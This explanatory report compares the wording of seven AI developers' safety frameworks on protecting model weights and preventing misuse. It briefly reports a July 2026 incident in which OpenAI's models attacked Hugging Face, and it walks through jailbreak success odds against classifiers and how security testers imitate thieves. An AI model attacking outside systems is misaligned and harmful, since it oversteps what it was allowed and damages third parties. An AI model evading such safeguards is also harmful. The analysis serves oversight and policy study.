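# How precisely AI developers' safety frameworks specify their safeguards

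## The frameworks and the kinds of wording they use

A frontier AI safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI company will check its most capable models for severe dangers, and what protections it will apply if it finds them. Companies use different titles, such as Responsible Scaling Policy or Preparedness Framework, but most follow the same plan. The company picks a few dangers, most often help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each, it describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model becomes a serious concern. It then describes the safeguards it will have in place once a model reaches that level.

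Many of the safeguards protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other computers, without the developer's filters or monitoring. Other safeguards limit what people can do with the model through the developer's own service, or what the model can do on its own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven covered the security of weights, and all twelve covered safeguards on deployed models. The companies broadly agree on which topics to cover, but how much each has promised depends on the wording.

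### The Seoul commitments

METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic (2023) published the first that September. OpenAI followed in December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists 17 May 2024 as the date of its framework's first version.

Four days later, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to do the same, and four more joined afterwards. The UK government published their pledge as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The original sixteen promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks. Six signatories, including Mistral AI, still had none, according to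 METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

The pledge contains very little about what the safeguards should be. The third commitment in ETO AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) requires each company to explain how it will identify and apply mitigations that keep risks "within defined thresholds". The signatories gave two examples, "modifying system behaviours" and "implementing robust security controls for unreleased model weights".

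A reader cannot tell from this commitment what a company has to install, because it names no controls, does not describe the thief they should stop, and includes no test for "robust". Each company defines its own thresholds. The word "unreleased" narrows the promise further, since the clause does not cover weights that a developer has published for anyone to download. The signatories also affirmed that they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for their weights, but any sum would satisfy that wording.

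The fourth commitment is firmer. The companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. This still depends on thresholds that each company sets itself.

Some of this open wording was presumably deliberate, since sixteen companies had to agree on a one-page text and each was to put the detail in its own framework.

### The current texts

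Companies revise these documents often, so any comparison of wording applies only to the editions compared. As of December 2026, these are the latest known editions from the seven main developers.

| Developer | Framework | Latest known edition | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, July 2026 | None known |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | Rewrite reported in August 2026; no version 3 known |
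| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | None as of late September 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Edition METR listed in December 2025 | Uncertain |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Edition METR listed in December 2025 | Uncertain |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Edition METR listed in December 2025 | Uncertain |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Edition METR listed in December 2025 | Uncertain |

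The last four rows rely on METR's list, which is a year old, so Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft may have changed their wording since. The list includes version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, and Anthropic has since issued a complete rewrite (version 3.0, in February 2026) and four further editions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the three texts with a firm date. It predates the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way. By November the company was describing new internal processes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), so its practice probably now differs somewhat from the published framework. Google DeepMind's text is more settled. Rijo (2026) found in *Google raises security to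 level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that version 3.1 was still the newest edition on the company's list more than five months after publication.

At least two of the companies have a second document because of California's Senate Bill 53, which requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which has the same name as Microsoft's main framework, on 28 May 2026. OpenAI's document also serves as a public summary for the EU's Code of Practice on general-purpose AI.

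OpenAI (2026) presented the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" and its companion, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as an application of parts of it. The companion matters more for legal purposes because its text designates it as OpenAI's framework under the California law. The statutory duty to comply would then seem to apply to the companion's wording, and a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework would remain voluntary.

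### The parts of a clause

A full safeguard clause has four parts. The first is a trigger, the event that starts the duty. The second is a safeguard or a result that the company must reach. The third is a test of sufficiency, a way to decide whether the safeguard is good enough. The fourth is binding force, which is whether the company must act or merely could.

OpenAI's general rule for models with "High" capability, which METR quotes from version 2, applies when a model crosses the High threshold. Before deployment, the company must have "robust and effective safeguards" that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". The test is weak because OpenAI judges what is sufficient, and an outsider with only this wording could not repeat the judgment.

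Triggers are often more exact than that. OpenAI sets its High threshold for biology and chemistry at a model that gives "novice" actors, people with a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year is useful because a new model might seem to add very little when measured against last year's models. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a Critical Capability Level marks the point at which an unmitigated model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A Tracked Capability Level is lower and covers harm that is significant but not severe. An alert threshold indicates that a model may reach a critical level before the company next assesses it.

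Developers still have to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and this is getting harder. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI writes in its companion document that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. If a company instead treats uncertain cases as below the threshold, its safeguard clause may never apply, however exact the wording.

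One way to test whether safeguards are sufficient is to attack them. The usual scale for security comes from RAND, a US research organisation, and has five levels, SL1 to SL5. At each higher level, the developer's security can withstand a more capable attacker, so a tester knows roughly whom to imitate. Google DeepMind's "Security Level 2+" starts from RAND's level 2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, according to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

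The test can also be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a safety case informs the assessment of any model that reaches a critical level. If the company publishes the case, outsiders can criticize the reasoning, but the company still decides whether it is good enough.

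Small differences in wording determine how far a framework binds a company. "Will" obliges the company to act, while "may" only permits it to. "Such as" turns a list of safeguards into a list of examples, any of which the company can leave out. In the editions METR quoted, Amazon's development team "will apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold, while xAI outlines quantitative thresholds and metrics that it "may utilize". Amazon commits to act without specifying the safeguards, whereas xAI gives specific measures without committing to use them. Judging the two sentences by their figures alone would therefore overrate xAI's.

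A framework can also loosen a duty by offering another way to meet it. Google DeepMind accepts the remaining risk of a model at a critical level if it meets several conditions. One is that security either reaches the recommended level or is "otherwise" adequate in the company's view, for example because it matches the security of other models with similar capability. The recommended level is quite specific, but the company does not automatically breach the framework by missing it.

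A company can also describe its safeguards in detail while stating that it is not bound to adopt them. In October 2024 Anthropic described its plans for ASL-3, the set of protections it first applied to a model in May 2025. More than one person would have to authorise access to the model weights, staff would need a hardware authentication device, and decoy weights would help to catch intruders. Anthropic called all of this "non-binding", so outsiders learned a good deal about its intentions but could not have held it to them.

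### Four kinds of wording

Frameworks differ most in how they describe the safeguard and its test. Four kinds of wording are worth telling apart.

A measured requirement sets a figure or cites a published technical specification, so an outsider could tell whether the company met it. A named measure identifies a concrete safeguard, such as encryption or an output filter, without specifying how well it must work. An outcome standard states the result the safeguards must achieve, often against a named kind of attacker, and leaves the means to the company. A bare adjective is a word like "robust" or "appropriate" with no measure, figure or defined result.

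Real clauses mix these kinds of wording. The third Seoul commitment combines an outcome standard (risks stay within thresholds) with a bare adjective (robust controls). A precise figure in one part of a document also does not make the other parts precise. In its companion document, OpenAI defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, then promises "appropriate safety mitigations" against it.

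Of the four kinds of wording, the bare adjective is the least useful to anyone who wants to check a safeguard. The other three, including figures, are harder to rank. A named measure can provide almost no protection: if every engineer holds the key, a company can truthfully say that it encrypts its weights, and they are still easy to steal. An outcome standard looks vaguer than encryption because it names no technology, but if it defines the attacker, the company can hire people to play that attacker and see whether they get in. Without a defined attacker, "prevent theft" is much harder to test, because any failure leaves open whether the company had promised to stop that thief.

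Numerical requirements make lapses easy to identify, but they can lead to rushed work, and they are useful only when developers can measure what they require. Anthropic's first framework required evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished the latest round three days late, and it then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, poorer tests. The same framework included a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin for further increases in scale. Anthropic's techniques could not predict this buffer with any confidence, so the company relied on observation and rough estimates.

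Companies have another reason to withhold detail about security. When Anthropic described its ASL-3 plans, it wrote that it had to balance transparency against the need to protect sensitive details. That is a reasonable ground for withholding network layouts and detection rules, but a weaker one for omitting the kind of attacker the defences should stop, since knowing that would help a thief very little.

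### One safeguard in four wordings

The company and all the clauses in this example are invented. Once a model reaches the company's biological threshold, the company wants to stop anyone from copying the model's weights over the network. The weights fill 1,000 gigabytes. One defence is to cap the traffic leaving the servers that hold them. With a cap of 1 gigabyte a day, a thief would need 1,000 days to copy everything.

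| Kind of wording | Invented clause | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Measured requirement | "We will limit outbound traffic from the servers that hold the weights to 1 gigabyte a day." | An auditor with the traffic logs can look for any day above 1 gigabyte. A single one is a breach. |
| Named measure | "We will limit outbound traffic from the servers that hold the weights." | Whether a limit exists. A limit of 500 gigabytes a day would comply, and would let the weights out in two days. |
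| Outcome standard | "We will stop a criminal group with ten skilled hackers, $1 million and no help from our staff from copying the weights." | A hired team with those means can try. If it succeeds, the company has missed its standard. If it fails, that is evidence for the company but not proof. |
| Bare adjective | "We will apply robust protection against copying of the weights." | Only that some protection exists. Even after a theft, the company could argue that its protection was robust and the thief exceptional. |

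Changing "will" to "may" removes the commitment from each kind of wording. With the measured clause, an auditor could still read the logs and report that 40 gigabytes left the servers one day, but the company would have broken no promise, because it never said it would apply the cap. With the named measure, the auditor could find that no limit exists and still have nothing to object to. The outcome standard largely stops being a standard when it reads "we may stop a criminal group". The hired team would learn something about the defences but could not say that the company had fallen short of its word. The promise of "robust protection" gave an outsider nothing to check even with "will".

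A common intermediate wording is "We will apply protections such as a limit on outbound traffic." This requires the company to apply some protection, but the limit is only an example, so an auditor has to accept a different protection in its place.

In all of these cases, an outsider needs access from the company, which owns the traffic logs and the results of the attacks it hires people to carry out. If the company lets no auditor in, nobody outside it can check even a clause that is checkable in principle.

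The clause with a numerical limit is not necessarily the safest either. If a burglar stole a disk holding the model weights, the company would still have kept to its limit of 1 gigabyte a day, because the data never crossed the network. The theft would count as a failure under the outcome standard if the burglar belonged to the kind of group that clause describes. If an employee took the disk, the company would have complied with both clauses despite losing the weights.

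## Clauses on protecting model weights from theft

Thieves can steal model weights by breaking into the company's network and copying the file, tricking an employee into giving up a password, paying an employee to copy the file, or taking the disk. Developers differ in which of these methods they write about, and even more in whether they promise to prevent them.

The comparison mainly covers models that have crossed a capability threshold but are below the framework's highest level. Amazon, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each give at least some detail at that level. The wording for Microsoft, Meta and xAI comes from the editions METR listed in December 2025.

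### Amazon's encryption and access controls

Amazon describes its protections in more technical detail than any of the other six companies. It stores model data, including the intermediate copies saved during training, with "AES-256 GCM encryption". AES is a published cipher and the US government's standard. Its 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, far too many for anyone to try. GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) is a way of running the cipher that also attaches a check value to the data, so that software can detect changes to the file. This matters because an intruder might want to change how a model behaves rather than steal it.

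Once a company has encrypted a file, it has to guard the key. Amazon keeps its keys in a key management service run by its cloud business, AWS, and says the service is certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3. FIPS 140-2 is a US government standard for equipment that holds cryptographic keys. At Level 3, the third of four levels, the equipment has to resist tampering, wipe its keys if someone opens the case, and check each operator's identity.

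One key encrypts the weights, and the key service encrypts that key with a second one, which stays inside the certified equipment. When a server needs the weights, it sends the encrypted key to the service, which decrypts and returns it if the server has permission. Someone who stole a disk would get only encrypted data, but an intruder who had taken over an authorised engineer's account could get the service to decrypt the key, just as the engineer can. The server also has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so encrypting the stored file does not protect the copy in use.

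The other two measures deal with some of this. Amazon runs its computing clusters in "Virtual Private Cloud" networks, which are sections of a shared data centre that software separates from other customers and from the internet, apart from connections the owner opens. Staff who want to work on model systems must use a company-managed computer, belong to the right permission group and have a hardware security token, a small device that proves who is logging in. A thief who tricks an employee into revealing a password therefore can't log in with the password alone.

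Amazon lists more controls in an appendix, some with specific numbers. Employees log in again with a hardware token at least once a day. The most sensitive operations need two people. The company keeps records of physical access to its data centres for at least ten years. It also designed its Nitro servers, which it uses for training and running models, so that its operators cannot log in to the main system board. According to Amazon, outside reviewers have validated this design.

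Anyone can look up Amazon's FIPS certificate without the company's help, because the US standards agency publishes a list of certified cryptographic equipment. The list would also expose a small inconsistency in Amazon's appendix, which describes the same key service as certified under FIPS 140-2 in one paragraph and validated under its successor, FIPS 140-3, in another. To check the rest, an auditor would need to see Amazon's settings and logs. Amazon records network traffic, including which machines exchanged data, and an auditor could search those records for a transfer the size of a model. However, the auditor would have to choose a threshold, because the framework doesn't specify how much outgoing data is too much.

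Amazon introduces these measures as part of its "existing security approach" and the appendix as an account of "current practices". The measures are worded like requirements, and one sentence says engineers "must" belong to the correct permission group and use a token. But that is a rule for Amazon's staff today, and Amazon doesn't promise outsiders that it will still apply next year.

Amazon's framework gives a great deal of detail about the company's ordinary operations but very little about what it would add for a dangerous model. Once Amazon determines that a model has reached a threshold, it "will implement" a set of security measures to prevent unauthorised access to the weights. These "will build on" its present practices. In the appendix, Amazon calls its current controls the baseline for "more advanced security approaches" that it is still designing.

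A company arguably cannot build on a practice it has dropped, so Amazon's list seems to have somewhat more force than a plain description would. The wording would easily allow Amazon to replace AES with another cipher, and probably to relax the two-person rule, but storing a dangerous model unencrypted would be hard to reconcile with it.

Amazon commits not to deploy a model if its measures cannot "appropriately mitigate" the risks. This commitment is also poorly suited to theft. It helps against misuse by customers, but a thief can take the weights from a training cluster months before any launch, and withholding the model would not make them any safer.

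### The practices OpenAI and Microsoft list

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a firmer promise but less technical detail. For models with High capability, the company writes that it "will require" sixteen practices across six areas.

| Area | Most specific content | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling and risk management | Internal and external assessments of the controls, with reports to leadership | How often, and how strong an attacker to assume |
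| Defence in depth | Separated networks, isolated workloads, data encryption, hardware-backed security | Which cipher, and who holds the keys |
| Access management | Multi-factor authentication, managed devices, logged access | How many people may have access |
| Secure development and supply chain | Automated code analysis, penetration testing, several people approving critical changes | What a supplier has to show |
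| Operational security | Log monitoring, on-call staff day and night, simulated attacks | How quickly to fix a known flaw |
| Auditing and transparency | Regular checks by third-party auditors, with public summaries | Which standards the auditors apply, and how often |

The access rules are the most firmly worded. Employees "must" log in from a managed device with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and the company "must" log their access. An auditor could check each of these requirements. One access rule is less firm, since access to the most capable models "may require additional approvals".

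Most of the other entries rely on imprecise words such as "regularly". OpenAI says it will fix known flaws through "consistent patching" but gives no deadline, even though an intruder can do far more with a flaw left open for two months than for two days. Round-the-clock staffing is the only one of the sixteen practices that includes a figure. Encryption is covered in two words within a list of defensive layers.

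OpenAI could have made the list much more exact by adopting a published standard. It comes close, writing that its practices "align with established frameworks such as" ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security; SOC 2, a type of audit that American accountants developed for service companies; NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls; and FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. An auditor can check much of what these documents contain. But a company can align its practices with a catalogue and still leave out some of the controls in it, and "such as" does not commit OpenAI to any one of the four.

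There is also some doubt about how binding "will require" is. The list is in an appendix whose title includes the word "illustrative". OpenAI warns at the start of that appendix that the safeguards are not "a definitive or comprehensive list" of what it will apply to a launch. Its promise to require the six areas comes a few pages later.

There are two ways to reconcile this. The warning may cover only the safeguards against misuse and misbehaving models, which fill the first part of the appendix, since the main text has a separate phrase for security, "appropriate security controls". Or it may cover everything, since the appendix's title includes "controls" and OpenAI elsewhere uses "safeguards" to mean "safety and security controls". The first reading is more natural, because "will require" would otherwise have almost no purpose, but OpenAI could cite the second reading if it wanted to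 drop one of the practices.

The framework's timing is better than Amazon's. It requires misuse safeguards for a model with High capability before deployment, but it requires security controls during development, when a thief could first take the weights.

AI Lab Watch, a newsletter about AI companies' safety practices, objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the safeguard sections generally do not specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This is mostly right about the security list. OpenAI promises to identify its adversaries and how they might get in, but it does not name the strongest adversary its defences should stop. An auditor could confirm that all sixteen practices were in place without knowing whether they were enough. The objection is too harsh about the access rules, which an auditor can check without such a standard.

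These practices are meant for High capability, one step below Critical, the top of OpenAI's scale. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI classified a model as Critical for the first time, so these practices can only be a minimum for that model.

OpenAI's companion document, the Frontier Governance Framework, has a second, more concrete list. OpenAI says it encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and controls access through measures such as multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person, and detailed logs. It also says it runs models in sandboxes, closed environments that by default restrict what data can leave. It reports an ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an auditor examines whether controls worked over a period of time. Certification is a much stronger claim than "aligning", because an outside body must issue the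 certificate. However, it concerns how the company manages security in general, and would not show that the weights are safe from a skilled thief.

This second list is "non-exhaustive", and the company introduces it with an unqualified "appropriate": "We implement appropriate security mitigations". The wording describes present practice, much like Amazon's, but its legal position is different because California's Senate Bill 53 seems to bind OpenAI to the companion's wording. If OpenAI stopped encrypting its weights, "are protected through encryption" in the companion might cause it more trouble than "will require" in the Preparedness Framework, though it is uncertain how a regulator would treat a sentence in the present tense. The list also gives the incident response team's hours as "27/7/365", apparently a typo that proofreading missed.

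Microsoft lists encrypted weights and restricted access among its "examples of requirements", which could mean two things. Every item on the list may be a requirement, with others left unlisted, in which case Microsoft has to encrypt the weights. Or the items may only be measures that Microsoft might require, so a given model could go without them. Microsoft probably intended the first meaning, but an auditor who found unencrypted weights would have to argue for that reading before calling the lack of encryption a breach.

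Even on the strict reading, both items are named measures with no test for whether Microsoft has carried them out. For example, access could count as restricted even if 500 people had it, because most of Microsoft's employees would not.

Deciding when these requirements apply also takes judgment. Microsoft rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical. According to METR's extracts, it uses qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility". One model could therefore face different security requirements depending on how its assessors interpret the evidence. Other developers rely on such judgments.

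### Security levels defined by the attacker

Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft mostly list their security measures. Google DeepMind instead recommends a level of security for each critical threshold and leaves the choice of measures for later. Its levels follow RAND's scale. Roughly, level 2 should stop opportunistic professional attackers, and level 3 should stop organised cybercrime groups and malicious insiders.

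Google DeepMind recommends its own "Security Level 2+" for all three of its misuse thresholds (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation). It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI development, and a higher level only for one that can fully automate the work of the company's research teams.

Google DeepMind also explains each choice. On weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from a stolen model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be as capable as the groups RAND had in mind for level 3. Its reasoning on cyberattacks is more debatable. It concedes that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that greatly assists such attacks, but still recommends level 2+ because society could adapt and defend itself with automated tools, and because stricter security would slow innovation. A reader might doubt, for example,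 that hospitals and power companies would adapt in time. OpenAI's and Amazon's lists include no comparable reasoning for readers to dispute.

For each security level, RAND's report gives a goal, which is the kind of attacker to withstand, and a set of "benchmarks", which are concrete measures. Google DeepMind adopts the goals but not the benchmarks. It has a decent argument for this, because RAND warned that the benchmarks were neither "a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Google DeepMind also expects its measures to "evolve substantially" as research continues.

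Apart from the benchmarks, the framework requires almost no specific measures. Level 2+ adds measures to RAND's level 2 that "may include, for example" teams that look for insider risks, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and simulated attacks by well-resourced opponents. They may also include sandboxes for untrusted inputs, checks of training data for signs of tampering, and a round-the-clock search for intruders. Because of this wording, Google DeepMind could skip any of these measures and still claim level 2+.

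An auditor would have to test the result instead, by hiring a team to imitate the attacker. Level 2+ is hard to test this way because it is not on RAND's scale. It is meant to cover insiders and well-resourced groups, which are roughly the attackers RAND's level 3 is supposed to stop. Yet Google DeepMind treats its own level 3 as stricter than level 2+, with extra measures to stop one person from gaining access alone and to prevent data from leaving. If a hired team broke in with a million dollars and a bribed employee, the framework does not make clear whether the team had beaten level 2+ or had only shown that the company had not reached level 3.

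Google DeepMind may not have to reach these levels at all, because its framework only uses the word "recommend" and addresses the recommendation to the whole field of frontier AI. frontierrisk's post on version 3.1, which welcomes level 2+, is therefore a little generous in describing the company as committing to a higher standard. Google DeepMind adds that the levels will be "of limited social utility" if other developers do not apply them. Its exception for security that it "otherwise" finds adequate also covers cases where it judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Such an exception is hard to avoid, since it makes little sense for a company to guard weights it is giving away.

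xAI also describes its security by reference to an attacker, though much more briefly. It writes of "appropriate information security standards" and ties them to theft by a "motivated non-state actor". The mention of an attacker turns what would be a bare adjective into an outcome standard.

It is hard to decide who counts as a "motivated non-state actor", which could mean a student working alone for a weekend or a criminal group with several million dollars and a contact inside the company. "Non-state" usefully excludes government hackers, but "motivated" describes how much attackers want the weights and doesn't specify their means. If an auditor hired a team to try to break in, xAI could dismiss a success by saying the team was better equipped than the attacker it had in mind, and a critic could dismiss a failure by saying the team was too weak.

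This vagueness contrasts with xAI's approach to assessing models. METR singles out xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, for their heavy use of quantitative benchmarks there. xAI could also describe the thief in numbers, by stating a budget, a number of people and a length of time.

### Anthropic's baseline and Meta's cost condition

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the company's security measures for its lowest weapons threshold only as "a number of noteworthy security controls". The threshold covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. The phrase does not specify how many controls there are, and "noteworthy" does not mean that they are effective.

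The words around the phrase are stronger. Anthropic says it "will maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, which include the security controls. It writes that "specifics may change" but that the measures will stay "equally or more robust". Anthropic would therefore break its promise if the controls became weaker than they were.

An outsider can use the baseline only if they know what it was. The policy links to Anthropic's May 2025 announcement of the ASL-3 protections, which is more concrete. Among other controls, the announcement describes limits on how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights, similar to the traffic cap in the invented example. But the specifics may change, so Anthropic is free to replace those limits with another measure that it considers as good.

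Suppose Anthropic replaced its limit on outgoing data with software that watches for unusual transfers. The limit slows down every thief, even one nobody has noticed, whereas the software might stop a theft at once or miss it completely. The policy has no scale for comparing the two, so Anthropic would decide whether the new arrangement was "equally robust". It promises to publish updates in its Risk Reports, which would at least let outsiders see that something had changed and argue about it, though it may redact sensitive details.

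In the same sentence, Anthropic is more precise about its output filters, promising that they will be at least as robust as a particular system it has already built. It could have set a similar standard for security, such as "at least as hard to break into as in May 2025, according to the same outside testers".

Alongside its own plans, Anthropic sets out what it thinks every developer should do. For this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that neither using nor stealing the model will make individuals and relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This probably requires precautions against "opportunistic theft", such as central control over which outside applications and software updates reach the company's machines. This standard is more useful to an auditor than "noteworthy" because it specifies an outcome and a type of attacker. Anthropic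 expects to meet it continuously but "cannot make guarantees", and promises only what the less informative wording describes.

Meta, too, weakens a fairly clear measure with a qualification. It limits who has access to the model and adds protections against theft, provided they are "commercially practicable". This clause covers models at Meta's critical threshold, the highest on its scale, so it is not strictly comparable with the other clauses. Meta has also promised to "stop development" at that threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk.

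The limit on access is a named measure that an auditor could begin to check. Meta must have a list of the people who can open the files, and the auditor could ask to see it and interview a few of them. But the auditor could not do much more without a maximum number of people to check the list against.

The condition about cost is more damaging. Suppose Meta's security staff proposed keeping the weights on machines with no internet connection, and its researchers replied that this would slow them down by a third. Meta could decide that the measure was not commercially practicable and leave it out. To dispute that, an auditor would need to know what the delay would cost, how much Meta could afford, and how much safer the weights would have been, and even then the two could reasonably disagree.

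Every company weighs cost against security, and Meta's framework says so openly. Google DeepMind's does too, where it declines to recommend a higher security level for cyber models. Google DeepMind weighed the cost publicly when it chose that level, and people can criticise the fixed recommendation that resulted. Meta's wording lets the company weigh the cost again, in private, each time somebody proposes a protection. This is only a difference of degree, because Google DeepMind's other exceptions give it similar freedom.

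### The seven developers side by side

OpenAI has two rows because its two documents differ in wording and legal status.

| Developer | Protection | Kind of wording | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | AES-256 GCM, keys in FIPS 140-2 Level 3 equipment, isolated networks, hardware tokens | Published specifications and named measures | Describes current practice. Amazon "will" add unspecified measures at a threshold |
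| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Sixteen practices in six areas | Mostly named measures | "Will require", in an appendix that OpenAI calls illustrative |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Encryption in storage and in transit, multi-party approval, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 | Named measures and published standards | Describes current practice, in the document OpenAI uses for California's law |
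| Microsoft | Encrypted weights, restricted access | Named measures | "Examples of requirements" |
| Google DeepMind | Level 2+ for misuse, level 3 for accelerated AI research | Outcome standard | Recommended, with exceptions that the company judges |
| Anthropic | "A number of noteworthy security controls" | Bare adjective, with the ASL-3 protections as a baseline | "Will maintain or improve" |
| Meta (critical threshold) | Limited access, protections against theft | Named measure | Subject to what is "commercially practicable" |
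| xAI | Standards tied to a "motivated non-state actor" | Outcome standard with a loosely defined attacker | Weak, since the framework covers procedures xAI "may utilize" |

No developer in the table both specifies its safeguards exactly and plainly promises to apply them to dangerous models. Amazon does only the first, and Anthropic only the second. OpenAI's access rules probably come closest, because multi-factor authentication, managed devices and logging are concrete measures and the company writes that they "must" be in place. They are also the least demanding measures in the table, and any large bank would already have them.

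Amazon's wording is the most precise of the seven. An auditor with access to its systems could check the storage settings to see which cipher protects the weights, confirm that the keys are in certified equipment, try to log in without a hardware token, and look for network connections that should not exist. Two competent auditors would probably reach the same answers. They could not tell from these checks how much money and skill a thief would need to get the weights, because Amazon does not say what kind of attacker its defences should withstand. If they found weights stored without encryption, they could report that Amazon's description was wrong, but it would be harder to show that Amazon had broken a commitment.

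Anthropic's phrase about noteworthy controls is the least precise. With the same access, an auditor could list the controls and would almost certainly find "a number" of them, but whether they were noteworthy would be a matter of judgment. The auditor would do better to ignore the phrase and use the baseline, comparing Anthropic's internal records of its controls in May 2025 with the present controls. If Anthropic had removed a control without replacing it, the auditor could call that a breach with some confidence, whereas the Amazon auditors could not do so for the unencrypted weights. If Anthropic had replaced it with a different control, the auditor would need a test for judging the replacement, which the policy does not provide.

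## Clauses on preventing misuse of deployed models

Someone who can't steal a model's weights can still open an account and ask the model for help. Developers mainly use four kinds of safeguard against this. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Input and output classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI models that read each request or answer and block the dangerous ones. Account monitoring checks for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations so the company can investigate and ban the user. Vetted access limits the riskiest abilities to customers whose identity and purpose the company has checked. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI released a model for finding and exploiting security flaws only to a small group of approved customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

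Users try to get past refusals and classifiers with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick the model or to hide what the user wants. The success rate of a single safeguard is a fairly poor measure of how hard this is. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of jailbreaks and each attempt is independent. A user who tries 100 of them has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the company bans an account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 5% per account, and the user will need around 20 accounts on average. How hard it is to open 20 accounts then matters as much as how good the classifier is.

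A precise misuse clause would therefore cover the safeguards in combination and specify how persistent an attacker they should stop, but none of the seven developers' clauses does both.

### OpenAI's procedure for choosing safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out a procedure instead of a fixed list. For a model that has reached a capability threshold, OpenAI goes through three steps before a launch:

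1. It identifies the plausible ways in which someone could use the model, as released, to cause severe harm.
2. For each of these routes, it identifies safeguards that would block it, whether they already exist or OpenAI still has to build them.
3. For each safeguard, it identifies a way to measure how well the safeguard works, and "an efficacy threshold", which is presumably the score the safeguard has to reach.

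In this invented example, OpenAI has a model that can help a beginner make a known pathogen. One route to misuse is to disguise the request as research for a novel. OpenAI picks an output classifier to block such requests, hires 50 biologists to attack the classifier for a week each, and decides that no more than one of them may get a usable answer. Another route is for a banned user to come back under a new name. OpenAI picks identity checks, asks testers to open as many false accounts as they can, and sets a limit of three.

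Staff then write a Safeguards Report, which matches each route to its safeguards, gives the evidence that they work, and estimates the remaining risk. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, which can recommend the launch, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

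The third step is the most demanding because OpenAI has to set an efficacy threshold for every safeguard. But the framework gives no thresholds and no rule for how strict they should be. OpenAI would still meet the requirement if its threshold allowed 25 of the 50 biologists to succeed instead of one. The framework also doesn't require OpenAI to set the threshold before it sees the test results, so the company could choose a score that its classifier had already reached.

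OpenAI suggests what it might measure. It groups its safeguards under three claims, and every plausible known route to severe harm must fall under at least one of them.

| Claim | Examples of safeguards | Possible measurements | Figure left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness: users can't get the dangerous help | Refusal training, removing dangerous knowledge from the training data, resistance to jailbreaks | Attacks by experts and software, with successes compared to the resources spent; jailbreak bounties | How much time or money a successful jailbreak should cost |
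| Usage monitoring: OpenAI catches users before the harm grows too large | Classifiers that flag requests, human review, bans | Share of harmful use detected, speed of human review, time to fix a known jailbreak, number of accounts testers can open unnoticed | The detection rate, the deadlines and the number of accounts |
| Trust-based access: the people with access won't cause the harm | Identity checks, gradual release to wider groups, limits on use | Monitoring for abuse as access widens | How much abuse should stop the expansion |

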